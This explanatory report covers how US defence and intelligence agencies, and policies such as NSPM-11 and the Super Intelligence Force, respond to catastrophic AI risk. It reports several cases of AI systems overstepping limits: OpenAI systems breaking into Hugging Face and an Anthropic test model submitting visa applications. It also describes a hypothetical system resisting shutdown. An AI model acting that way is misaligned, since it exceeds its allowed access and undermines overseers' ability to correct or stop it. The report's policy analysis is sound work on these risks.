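# How defence and intelligence agencies deal with catastrophic AI risk

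## The agencies, the risks and the main decisions since 2021

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes or enables mass death, the collapse of vital systems or a lasting loss of human control. Defence and intelligence agencies deal with this risk in several roles. They use the most advanced AI and protect it from theft by rival states, and since 2024 some have helped test how dangerous the newest systems are. These systems are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, built by private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

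These roles conflict. An agency that wants its analysts to use a model soon has some reason not to look too hard for faults in it. The officials who know most about a weapon are also the least free to discuss publicly whether a model would help someone build it. In the United States, President Donald Trump put his Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new task force on AI in October 2026.

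### The kinds of danger

"Catastrophic AI risk" can mean any of three quite different things, and much of the disagreement about security agencies arises because people mean different ones.

Misuse is harm that people do by using AI deliberately. Suppose a criminal gang tells a model to find an unknown flaw in the control software of a regional power grid, write a program that exploits it and cut the supply in midwinter, and the model does exactly that. Officials try to measure this danger by uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's success at a dangerous task compared with the tools that person would otherwise have. If the gang could have done the same with a search engine and a month of work, the uplift is small. In a memorandum of 13 October 2026, quoted in the National Law Review, the US Justice Department listed possible offenders, including foreign states and the groups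 they sponsor, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against the intentions of those responsible for them and nobody can readily correct or stop them. A small real case of such behaviour occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous systems acted outside their constraints and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. According to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, the breach was the first in a series of such incidents at OpenAI. The damage was nowhere near catastrophic, but the worry is that people might be unable to undo a similar failure in a more capable system with access to more machines.

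Military use of AI can lead to accidents or escalation even when nobody intends harm and the systems obey their operators. For example, two navies might each let software direct armed drones in a disputed strait. One system could mistake a sharp turn by the other side's drones for an attack and fire. The other could fire back, and the fleets could be exchanging missiles before an officer on either side had looked at a screen. Officers would have been able to stop either system by pressing a button, but they would not have had time.

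One event can involve more than one kind of risk. If a foreign intelligence service steals a frontier model and removes its safeguards, the likely result is misuse. If the service is also worse than the developer at containing the model, the theft could also lead to loss of control.

### What each agency does

The Defense Department, also called the Department of War since September 2025, runs the US armed forces and buys AI for uses ranging from office work to combat. Its central AI office supports the Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data for commanders, and the War Data Platform, a data service. The office took the name Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, its programmes stayed the same. The department also runs GenAI.mil, a hub where its staff use generative AI.

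The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications, and protects national security systems, the networks that carry classified and military information. Its AI Security Center works with companies on protecting AI. Since June 2026 the NSA has also been in charge of designing a classified test of what frontier models can do in cyber operations.

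The Director of National Intelligence heads the US intelligence community and is the president's principal intelligence adviser. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the director also oversees the National Intelligence Program and coordinates the agencies' work.

The Energy Department is on the list because its National Nuclear Security Administration looks after the US nuclear stockpile, and its weapons laboratories employ people who can tell whether a model's answer about nuclear bomb design is right.

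The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian government networks. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies and offers tools and services to states, local authorities and the operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water.

Two more government bodies test AI models but are not security agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, works with developers to test models' dangerous capabilities and safeguards before release (pre-deployment evaluation). It also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several US agencies who work on the national security risks of AI models. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models and is CAISI's nearest foreign counterpart.

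Security agencies are involved alongside civilian testers partly because they hold classified information about weapons and about who is trying to get them. A civilian scientist who asks a model about a pathogen or a warhead can tell whether the reply looks plausible, but may need that information to judge whether it is correct and whether it goes beyond the open literature.

The agencies are also customers. In July 2026 the Defense Department gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order for integration work on the War Data Platform alone, ExecutiveGov reported. A buyer that large can write conditions into its contracts. Its own use of AI in combat creates the third kind of danger.

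Another risk is theft. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, and anyone who copies it gets the capability without paying for the training. Trump has told the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from the research arm of the US Congress, that work could include shared threat information, joint testing and technical support. But the briefing also warns that if companies hand over sensitive details of their models, and agencies store them beside data on cyber threats, the government's own systems become a more attractive target.

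### The sequence of decisions

Presidents have made most of the formal US decisions on this subject by executive order or memorandum, which a successor can cancel with a signature. Two of the documents below have already been cancelled this way.

- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI.
- October 2024: Biden issued NSM-25, a memorandum on AI and national security.
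- 20 January 2025: Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on the day he returned to office.
- June 2025: The Commerce Department gave the US AI Safety Institute its present name, CAISI.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (EO 14409), which provides for classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and voluntary early access for the government.
- 5 June 2026: Trump replaced NSM-25 with NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in the national security agencies.
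- 29 September 2026: The heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safety at the White House, and on the same day Trump signed Executive Order 14434, on the term "Super Intelligence".
- 4 October 2026: Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, with Clayton at its head.

The Congressional Research Service sees in this record an apparent move from AI safety to AI security. It uses "safety" to mean work such as aligning AI with human values, and "security" to mean protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. Its caution is justified, because NSPM-11 still requires the systems that agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and some of the tasks in EO 14409 resemble tasks in the Biden order that Trump had cancelled. The change is clearer in what officials test first, which is now a model's skill in cyber operations.

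### The Super Intelligence Force

Executive Order 14434 requires federal departments to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, websites and reports, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force's subject is therefore AI in general. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, but the official term does not have that meaning.

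Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force and leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (the consumer protection and competition regulator); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. The four report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. None of these six members comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, or from the Energy Department.

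Clayton is a lawyer who spent more than two decades at Sullivan & Cromwell, where he helped set up the cybersecurity practice, and then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. He was the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan before he took over the intelligence post in August 2026. He has not worked in the technology industry. Trump's earlier "AI czar", the investor David Sacks, has stepped down but still advises the president.

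Trump told the Force to coordinate federal work so that the United States stays ahead in AI, and to protect Americans' interests, two aims that may conflict. The Force must also recommend within 120 days what part the federal government should play. Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that the Force is to look at existing laws and at steps Congress might take. It will also review how companies report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) to the authorities.

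The 120 days end on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, at its first official meeting, and Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, counts from that date, which moves the end to 12 February.

The Force acted before it had a charter. A model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) identified this incident as the reason for the Force's first "action". In the same week, the Force's four leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification, weak corrective action or "a failure to take responsibility" (quoted in full in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The incident was far from catastrophic, but it looks like a minor instance of the second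 kind of danger, and the head of US intelligence responded within days of his appointment to the Force.

At the 15 October meeting, the members agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The report is to cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses); and "model control and accountability". The first two mainly concern misuse, and the third is close to the risk of loss of control. None is specifically about accidents or escalation in military use, even though the chair runs the intelligence community and one of his deputies is a senior Pentagon official.

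The members also divided up the work. Michael is to build the system through which AI developers give the government early warning of incidents. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the September accord. Another committee, which includes the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, will coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection. The White House account of the meeting, which NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reproduces in part, records no discussion of new laws or rules. So for now, the government can back its warning to companies only with existing law and whatever pressure the president applies.

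Other parts of the government have since organised their work around the Force. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which it had created by the memorandum of 13 October. The task force is the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group, and its members include representatives of the FBI and the department's National Security Division. When the task force asks, prosecutors are to notify it before they open investigations or bring charges in cases involving AI. The National Law Review expects this to slow some investigations.

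The most specific results so far came on 3 December 2026, when members of the Force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines for the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, according to the White House, the companies agreed that by 31 December each would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. The companies are also to announce by then how they will introduce controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for those controls are to be in place by 31 January 2027, and by then each company "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

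The phrase about unexpected access describes the Hugging Face breach fairly well, so the accord covers loss of control even if nobody at the White House used the term. The commitments remain voluntary, and the wording "will aim" gives companies a lot of latitude. Still, both dates fall before the Force's deadline, however that deadline is counted, so Clayton and his colleagues will be able to see which companies have met them before recommending whether voluntary promises are enough.

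## The case that falling behind is the greater danger

Clayton had already said that he worries most that another country might get ahead. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal on 3 October 2026, the day before Trump announced his appointment to the Force. As quoted in AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), he argued that being behind adds to the risks officials have identified and to those they have not, particularly risks from adversaries. He said that being first would make those risks easier to address.

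This is a claim about safety as well as power, and much of the administration shares it. In June 2026 Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (article posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). In November Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Air Force Secretary Troy Meink has called AI a race the United States cannot lose (Népszava, *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, a Hungarian article that draws on Politico).

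This view predates the current administration. In May 2023, under Biden, the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, answered calls for a six-month halt to AI development with a flat "No" (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*). The view also has support outside the executive branch. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that technology executives and lawmakers at the Hill and Valley Forum had both described the AI race as an existential battle.

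### The argument step by step

Put together from what these officials have said, the argument has four steps:

1. America's rivals will go on developing AI whatever America does.
2. The country in the lead gains a military advantage, and it also gains the best means of handling dangers that nobody has foreseen.
3. A country that slows down gives up both.
4. Heavy rules slow only the side that obeys them, so they amount to a slowdown by one side.

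Clayton lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as rivals, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Only China is close to the frontier, and officials give different accounts of how far behind it is. In a clip played on Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Bessent said China was "trailing substantially". Michael put the gap at six months to a year, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. If Michael is right, a one-year pause that China did not join would use up the whole American lead.

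The Epoch Times consulted ten defence and cybersecurity experts for *Is America Winning The AI Race?* (Svab, 2026). Most agreed that the United States leads in frontier models, computing power and chips. They also thought that China could build rival models at a fraction of the cost and use its manufacturing capacity to put them into products quickly. Svab adds, citing unnamed insiders, that Beijing suspects American safety proposals are a way to find out what China can do. Still, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, so a rival that refuses to stop may accept some limits.

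Military advantage is the more familiar of the two benefits that a lead in AI is supposed to bring. McDaniel Wicker, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Svab interviewed, compares the present to the period when America alone had the atomic bomb. He expects that if China pulled well ahead, it would use the advantage to make decisions faster. Wicker works for a company that sells AI-based intelligence analysis, so he has a commercial interest. Michael gives the more recent example of the war in Ukraine, which he said caught the Pentagon "flat-footed" on drones because "we just didn't imagine it". He says the United States now has about 500,000 drones, while Ukraine expects to build eight to ten million this year.

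The argument is also that the country that leads in AI has time to prepare for unforeseen dangers. For example, the newest models might be able to find a hidden flaw in the software that runs a country's water pumps. If an American company has such a model a year before anyone else, it can tell the government, and the utilities have a year to fix the flaw. If a hostile intelligence service has it first, the utilities may not learn of the flaw until an attack cuts off the water. Bessent made a similar point when he told CNBC that the best defence was for American laboratories "to continue at the frontier".

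In the same interview, Bessent wrongly claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models; OpenAI's own systems broke into Hugging Face in July. This matters to the argument because a lead over China does little against a fault in an American model. At most, a lead lets companies find such faults early, while the models are still weak enough to correct.

The administration's favourite comparison for delay is arms control. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reported in September 2026 that Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's central AI office, said "Unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach." The comparison fits a long pause better than a short one, because a country that stops training new models for three months keeps all its existing ones, unlike a country that scraps its missiles.

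Michael told CNBC on 16 September that governments could either regulate AI in advance, as Europe does, or let companies build it, then enforce existing law when something goes wrong. He prefers the second approach. Asked about the Hugging Face breach, he said he did not know what kind of regulation would have stopped it, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. Clayton has likewise pointed to consumer-protection and product-liability law. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, ranks overregulation among the chief obstacles America faces in the competition.

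Enforcement after the fact works for ordinary harms such as a data breach, where a court can make the company pay. It would do little about an engineered epidemic, because no company could pay for the damage and the deaths would already have happened. The case for relying on existing law is therefore weakest for catastrophic risks.

People who hold this view oppose a general slowdown in AI development, but not all government power over AI companies. Michael has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. Trump told Fox News in November that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, so long as it did not "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

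### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this argument official policy in the Department of War's AI strategy, a memorandum dated 9 January 2026. He directed the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The strategy does not define "alignment". In AI research, the word means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. If Hegseth meant that, he was telling the armed forces to field systems whose goals might be slightly wrong. But elsewhere the strategy uses "aligned" to mean agreeing with a policy, so he may only have meant that offices should not wait until everyone agrees.

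Hegseth's practical orders are clearer. The central AI office must arrange with suppliers for the newest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat delivery on that schedule as a primary criterion when choosing models. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI will have their funding reviewed. Hegseth also ordered seven pace-setting projects, including one on swarms, one on AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and one meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

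Hegseth's list of "blockers" to remove includes test and evaluation, the process by which the military finds out whether equipment works. In a speech that month he said the department would treat barriers in testing, data sharing and contracting as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He has a fair point, because a test that takes two years is useless for a model that its maker will replace in six months. But the strategy does not distinguish a slow test from a necessary one, and a board with a mandate to remove barriers has little reason to make that distinction.

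Stanley said in September that up to two million people a week were using GenAI.mil, and that perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department had used AI before it opened. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, written by Elise Annett and James Giordano for the National Defense University, argues that the rapid spread of commercial models across military networks is more than a convenience and also changes who holds the authority to decide.

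### NSPM-11, the fullest official statement

Trump extended the approach from the Pentagon to all the national security agencies on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which made the change, promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" and accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The accusation supports the case for staying ahead, since a lead matters more for safety if the rival is careless.

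The policy has four "pillars". Under adoption, agencies look for missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay". Under adaptation, they start from commercial or open-source AI and build their own only where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. Assurance covers the quality and security of the systems they adopt. Accountability forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for compliance.

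Trump told the agencies to bring in models from several vendors quickly, and to close the gap between what the public can use and what agency staff can use. Using several vendors is partly meant to keep an agency from depending on a single supplier that might fail or withdraw. The memorandum also bars suppliers from disabling or altering a system without the government's approval, which reflects the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum, eight AI companies had already agreed in May to put their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks.

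Much of the memorandum is about protecting America's lead, which is worth little if a rival can copy it. Besides working with willing companies on threats and data centres, agencies may help them vet their staff. The need for vetting became clearer in October 2026, when the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Clayton cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake America, though he did not claim that a foreign state was behind it.

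Trump also asked for protection against malicious distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. Elbaum (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries need not breach the Pentagon's systems, because they can extract the logic of the public models those systems are built on. This complicates Hegseth's 30-day rule, because the public release that starts the Pentagon's clock also lets Chinese developers start copying the model.

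Other departments have added protections. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to stop companies based in China from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. On the same day the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). Yet the government also licenses sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. These sales are hard to reconcile with Bessent's warning, quoted by Svab, that there is "no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". Most of Svab's experts thought the warning was exaggerated.

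NSPM-11 also requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI, from chips to applications to government policy, wherever it threatens American security or competitiveness. This follows from the argument about falling behind, because Washington needs such intelligence to judge how large the American lead is.

The memorandum defines four qualities that every system must have, which a program that searches satellite photographs of a harbour for warships can illustrate. The program is reliable if it performs as required under given conditions, such as finding the ships on a clear day. It is robust if it keeps working in conditions nobody planned for, such as smoke from a burning refinery. It is steerable if people can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues the objectives it has been given, such as switching to fuel barges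 when an analyst asks for them. It is controllable if people can monitor what it does and correct it if, for example, it starts deleting photographs that are hard to read.

### Which risks the memorandum covers

NSPM-11 leaves some room for the more exotic dangers. Trump told agencies to give priority to research on controllability, which is close to the opposite of loss of control. But the requirement applies to the systems that agencies adopt, not to the wider harm that AI could do to the country.

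A model could meet all four standards and still be dangerous to the public. It might answer every question from intelligence analysts correctly, obey its operators and shut down when told. If the same model is sold to the public, it might also give a competent biology student the missing steps for making a virus more contagious. No provision in the public text of NSPM-11 directs an agency to check for this, and the memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. The tests under EO 14409 measure what models can do, but only in cyber operations. NSPM-11 also calls for a classified annex, which may go further.

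The memorandum addresses harm to the country from AI in general only in its instruction on intelligence, and that instruction covers only foreign AI. This is consistent with the argument from competition, in which the threat comes from the adversary.

Specialists disagree about how well this manages risk. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, takes the more favourable view in Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He notes that Biden's framework sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary tests, while Trump's brings testing inside the security agencies and makes assurance a contract requirement. He thinks this treats speed and safeguards "as joint requirements rather than a trade-off". He adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and wants Congress to write the main elements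 into law.

Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, sees more continuity than change between Biden's memorandum and NSPM-11. His doubts are about the officials who will carry out the new one, since rules on accountability work only if officials respect outside checks. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a larger break. It finds that NSPM-11 keeps Biden's language on human accountability but drops his several layers of review before deployment, and it notes that more speed has historically meant less accountability. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, is harsher. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the assurances on constitutional rights "lip service".

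Nguyen is right that a contract can bind a supplier more tightly than a voluntary test can. But a Pentagon contract protects the Pentagon, and most of the people a catastrophic misuse of AI would hurt are not parties to that contract.

### Whether anyone spends the lead on safety

Whether a lead makes everyone safer depends on what the leader does with it. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and a new model behaves strangely in testing. They could study the problem for three months and still release the model six months before anyone in China had its equal. The lead would then have made the release somewhat safer. But an official who thinks a shorter lead is the greater danger will object to that delay and, for the same reason, to any later one. If that view prevails, the lead will never be used to improve safety.

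Something like this happened in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed calls for a slowdown. Their companies hold much of the American lead. The three men were proposing to give up part of it, but Trump and Stanley refused.

Officials have some reason to be wary of the companies' advice. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reported that in March 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic cited competition with China when asking Washington for favourable policies. OpenAI warned that the race would be "effectively over" if American firms could not train on copyrighted material. Michael suspects talk of danger now serves established companies in a similar way. Even if he is right about their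 motives, someone still has to decide when a lead is large enough to allow more caution. The public texts of the January strategy and NSPM-11 give no such threshold.

There is some evidence on the other side. CNA reported that under the September accord, companies are to monitor the alignment of their models "around critical areas", and Michael has suggested that companies could voluntarily pause some work while they study the risks. He also says that the military is still quite conservative about AI in combat and that there must be "appropriate human judgment at every level". These claims about combat are harder to assess. The American military used an AI targeting system in planning the February 2026 strike in Iran that hit a girls' school and killed more than 100 people. The government has not published its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software contributed to the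 mistake.

There is even less room for caution if the race depends more on using AI than on inventing it. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* thinks a three-month gap between models "can disappear quickly" if the other side is better at putting them to work. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, also holds that leading takes more than building the most advanced models, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *What Winning the AI Race Really Means*. If they are right, every extra week of testing before deployment reduces the advantage. That helps to explain Hegseth's hurry, and it makes the Pentagon less likely ever to feel far enough ahead to slow down.

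Clayton replies that speed and safety are compatible. In a CNBC interview on 30 September, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he said that America had "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". He said the Securities and Exchange Commission had likewise promoted investment while protecting investors during his years there.

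These are good examples, but they point towards more regulation than he or Michael has asked for. A new airliner needs a government certificate before it carries passengers, and a company generally has to register its shares with the Commission before it sells them to the public. American aviation led the world for decades under this kind of advance regulation.

People who hold this view can reply more strongly that a Chinese lead would be worse. If Beijing is as careless as NSPM-11 claims, keeping the American lead is better than losing it, even if nobody uses it to improve safety. This is a serious objection to a long pause by America alone, but a much weaker one to three months of extra testing by a country that is nine months ahead. It also assumes that the danger depends mainly on who owns the most capable system. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, disputes that assumption in *DoD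 & AGI Preparedness*. He counts competition with China as only one of two races now under way. An American victory in that race would not settle whether AI will, in the words of his warning, "submit to law or become law unto itself".

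## The case that governments must prepare for AI catastrophe

Beall's warning belongs to a different view, which starts from a government's duty to prepare for disasters. States keep vaccines for epidemics that may never come and rehearse evacuations around nuclear power stations that have run safely for decades. People who hold this view want officials to prepare for catastrophic AI risk, including loss of control, in the same way, and they need not think a catastrophe is likely.

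Suppose there is a one in a hundred chance that an AI-enabled attack will kill a million Americans in the next ten years. That is 1,000 deaths a year on average, and a government that ignored a hazard of that size in any other field would look negligent. The weak point of this argument is the probability, which is largely a matter of judgement. Engineers can estimate the odds of a reactor accident from decades of operation and past accidents, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes.

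*Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a September survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents were serving or had served in the Defense Department. The survey measures worry and cannot establish the true odds, but defence planners routinely prepare for events they consider much less likely than one in ten.

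A society might not get a second chance after an engineered epidemic or the release of an AI system that nobody could switch off. Waiting for evidence is often sensible when a society can recover and learn from each failure, as it could when governments made cars safer largely by studying crashes. To guard against failures that can't be reversed, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) calls for "a wide margin of safety", with several overlapping controls so that no single failure is fatal. Clayton could answer that losing the lead to China might be just as permanent. The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to act early, but it doesn't settle how officials should divide their effort between safety and speed.

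Companies cannot prepare alone, because they do not see the security agencies' classified information. A company can test whether its model explains how to make a nerve agent, but it cannot know whether an intelligence service is watching a group that already has the chemicals and is stuck on one step. The model would be an emergency if it supplied that step, but a much smaller problem if it explained only the steps the group had already mastered.

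### RAND's five problems

On 25 March 2025, Jim Mitre gave the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity panel a short list of problems to prepare for. Mitre directs work on global and emerging risks at RAND, a non-profit research organisation that has advised the US government on defence since the Cold War. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), drew on a paper that he and his colleague Joel Predd had published the month before. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans.

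His first problem is the "wonder weapon". An AI system might become so good at finding security flaws in an enemy's networks that one surprise attack would leave the enemy unable to strike back. Whoever had such a weapon first could upset the military balance within days.

Systemic shifts would be slower. AI could change which kinds of forces win wars, for example by helping those who search at the expense of those who hide. If software could detect submarines in ocean noise, a navy that relied on hidden submarines would lose much of its strength without a shot being fired. Mitre cites historical work by Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, for the claim that adopting a technology well usually matters more than inventing it.

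The problem of empowered nonexperts is the familiar risk of misuse. Mitre imagines AI as a "malicious mentor" that explains, step by step, how to make a dangerous weapon. He grants that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building it, but AI agents may narrow the gap because they can carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

Mitre uses "artificial entities" to mean AI systems autonomous enough to count as actors in their own right. The risk of losing control arises with these systems. A system could resist being turned off without any hostility to people, because a shutdown command would interfere with its task, such as keeping a computer network running.

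The last problem is instability caused by the race itself. Mitre warns that governments will act on possibly mistaken beliefs about a rival's AI. If Beijing thought an American company was a few weeks from a wonder weapon, it might attack the company's data centres, even if the company was years away or had no such plan.

Mitre has also stressed that easing one problem can worsen another, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of his remarks. For example, the policy of staying ahead guards against a Chinese wonder weapon but gives China more reason to fear an American one. Mitre offered the list to the senators as a way to check whether the next National Defense Strategy had left anything out. The list works well for that purpose but is less help with a budget, because he did not rank the problems or say how likely each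 one was.

### The Gladstone report

*Defense in Depth* is the most ambitious plan of this kind that the US government has paid for. In late 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, the State Department commissioned it from Gladstone AI, which GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes as a four-person firm in its second year. Beall was one of the three authors. The cover states that their views do not reflect those of the department or the government, although people call the document "the State Department report".

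Over thirteen months, Harris and colleagues consulted more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, cloud companies, security specialists and contacts at the leading AI companies. Those contacts included both executives and researchers, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*. Interviews are a good way to learn what insiders fear but will not say in public, though they cannot measure what a model can do.

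The authors worried about weaponisation and loss of control, and thought that competition between companies made both more likely. They proposed that the government act in stages:

- In the first one to three years, the executive branch would set up an observatory to follow advanced AI, impose temporary safety rules on developers, and control the supply of advanced chips.
- Officials would meanwhile train for AI emergencies, agree on warning signs, write contingency plans and pay for research on safety and alignment.
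- From about the fourth year, a new regulator created by Congress, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, would license AI development. Companies would face civil and criminal liability, and officials would have emergency powers.
- The United States would then seek international law on AI safeguards and an International AI Agency to check that countries complied.

The paper borrows an idea from nuclear arms control to decide how strict the rules should be. A country's breakout time is how long it would need to make enough material for a bomb. The "AI breakout timeline" is how long someone would need to train, from scratch, a model equal to the best in existence. The paper's example regime aims for a timeline of 18 months for a model equal to OpenAI's GPT-4, on worst-case assumptions. If the authorities learned that a hostile group had begun to collect chips, they would have a year and a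 half to stop it. Better training methods would shorten that time, so regulators would have to keep tightening the limits to preserve it.

One dispute was over how much computing power should trigger the regulator's involvement. The report suggested a threshold just above what companies had used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. *On the Gladstone Report*, a mixed review on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply in which Gladstone said the number was only an example. The reviewer accepted the correction.

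Companies have since released many models well beyond GPT-4 without a licence, and no catastrophe has followed. This is evidence that the example threshold was too low, but it is weaker evidence against the plan as a whole, since the authors wrote that the timing and degree of the risk were "highly uncertain" and that some of their recommendations might be flawed. They also admitted that too much regulation could harm innovation.

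Congress has not created the licensing agency, but the cheaper proposals have made more progress. For example, the early-warning system that Michael is to build for the Super Intelligence Force resembles the warning framework that Gladstone proposed.

### What NSM-25 ordered

Biden adopted part of the preparedness view in NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (Executive Office of the President, 2024), which he issued on 24 October 2024. It warns of misuse and adds that harm "could occur even without malicious intent". Biden divided the testing of frontier models among several agencies, and developers took part voluntarily. He set the deadlines in days, so the dates below are counted from the day of issue.

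| Agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, through its AI Security Center | Develop rapid classified tests of models' ability to help with cyberattacks | 21 February 2025 |
| Energy Department, mainly its National Nuclear Security Administration | Seek to develop rapid tests of nuclear and radiological risk | 21 February 2025 |
| Energy Department | Complete the first such evaluations, within 30 days of receiving a model | 22 April 2025 |
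| AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) | Test at least two frontier models before release | 22 April 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Issue guidance to developers on testing and managing risks | 22 April 2025 |
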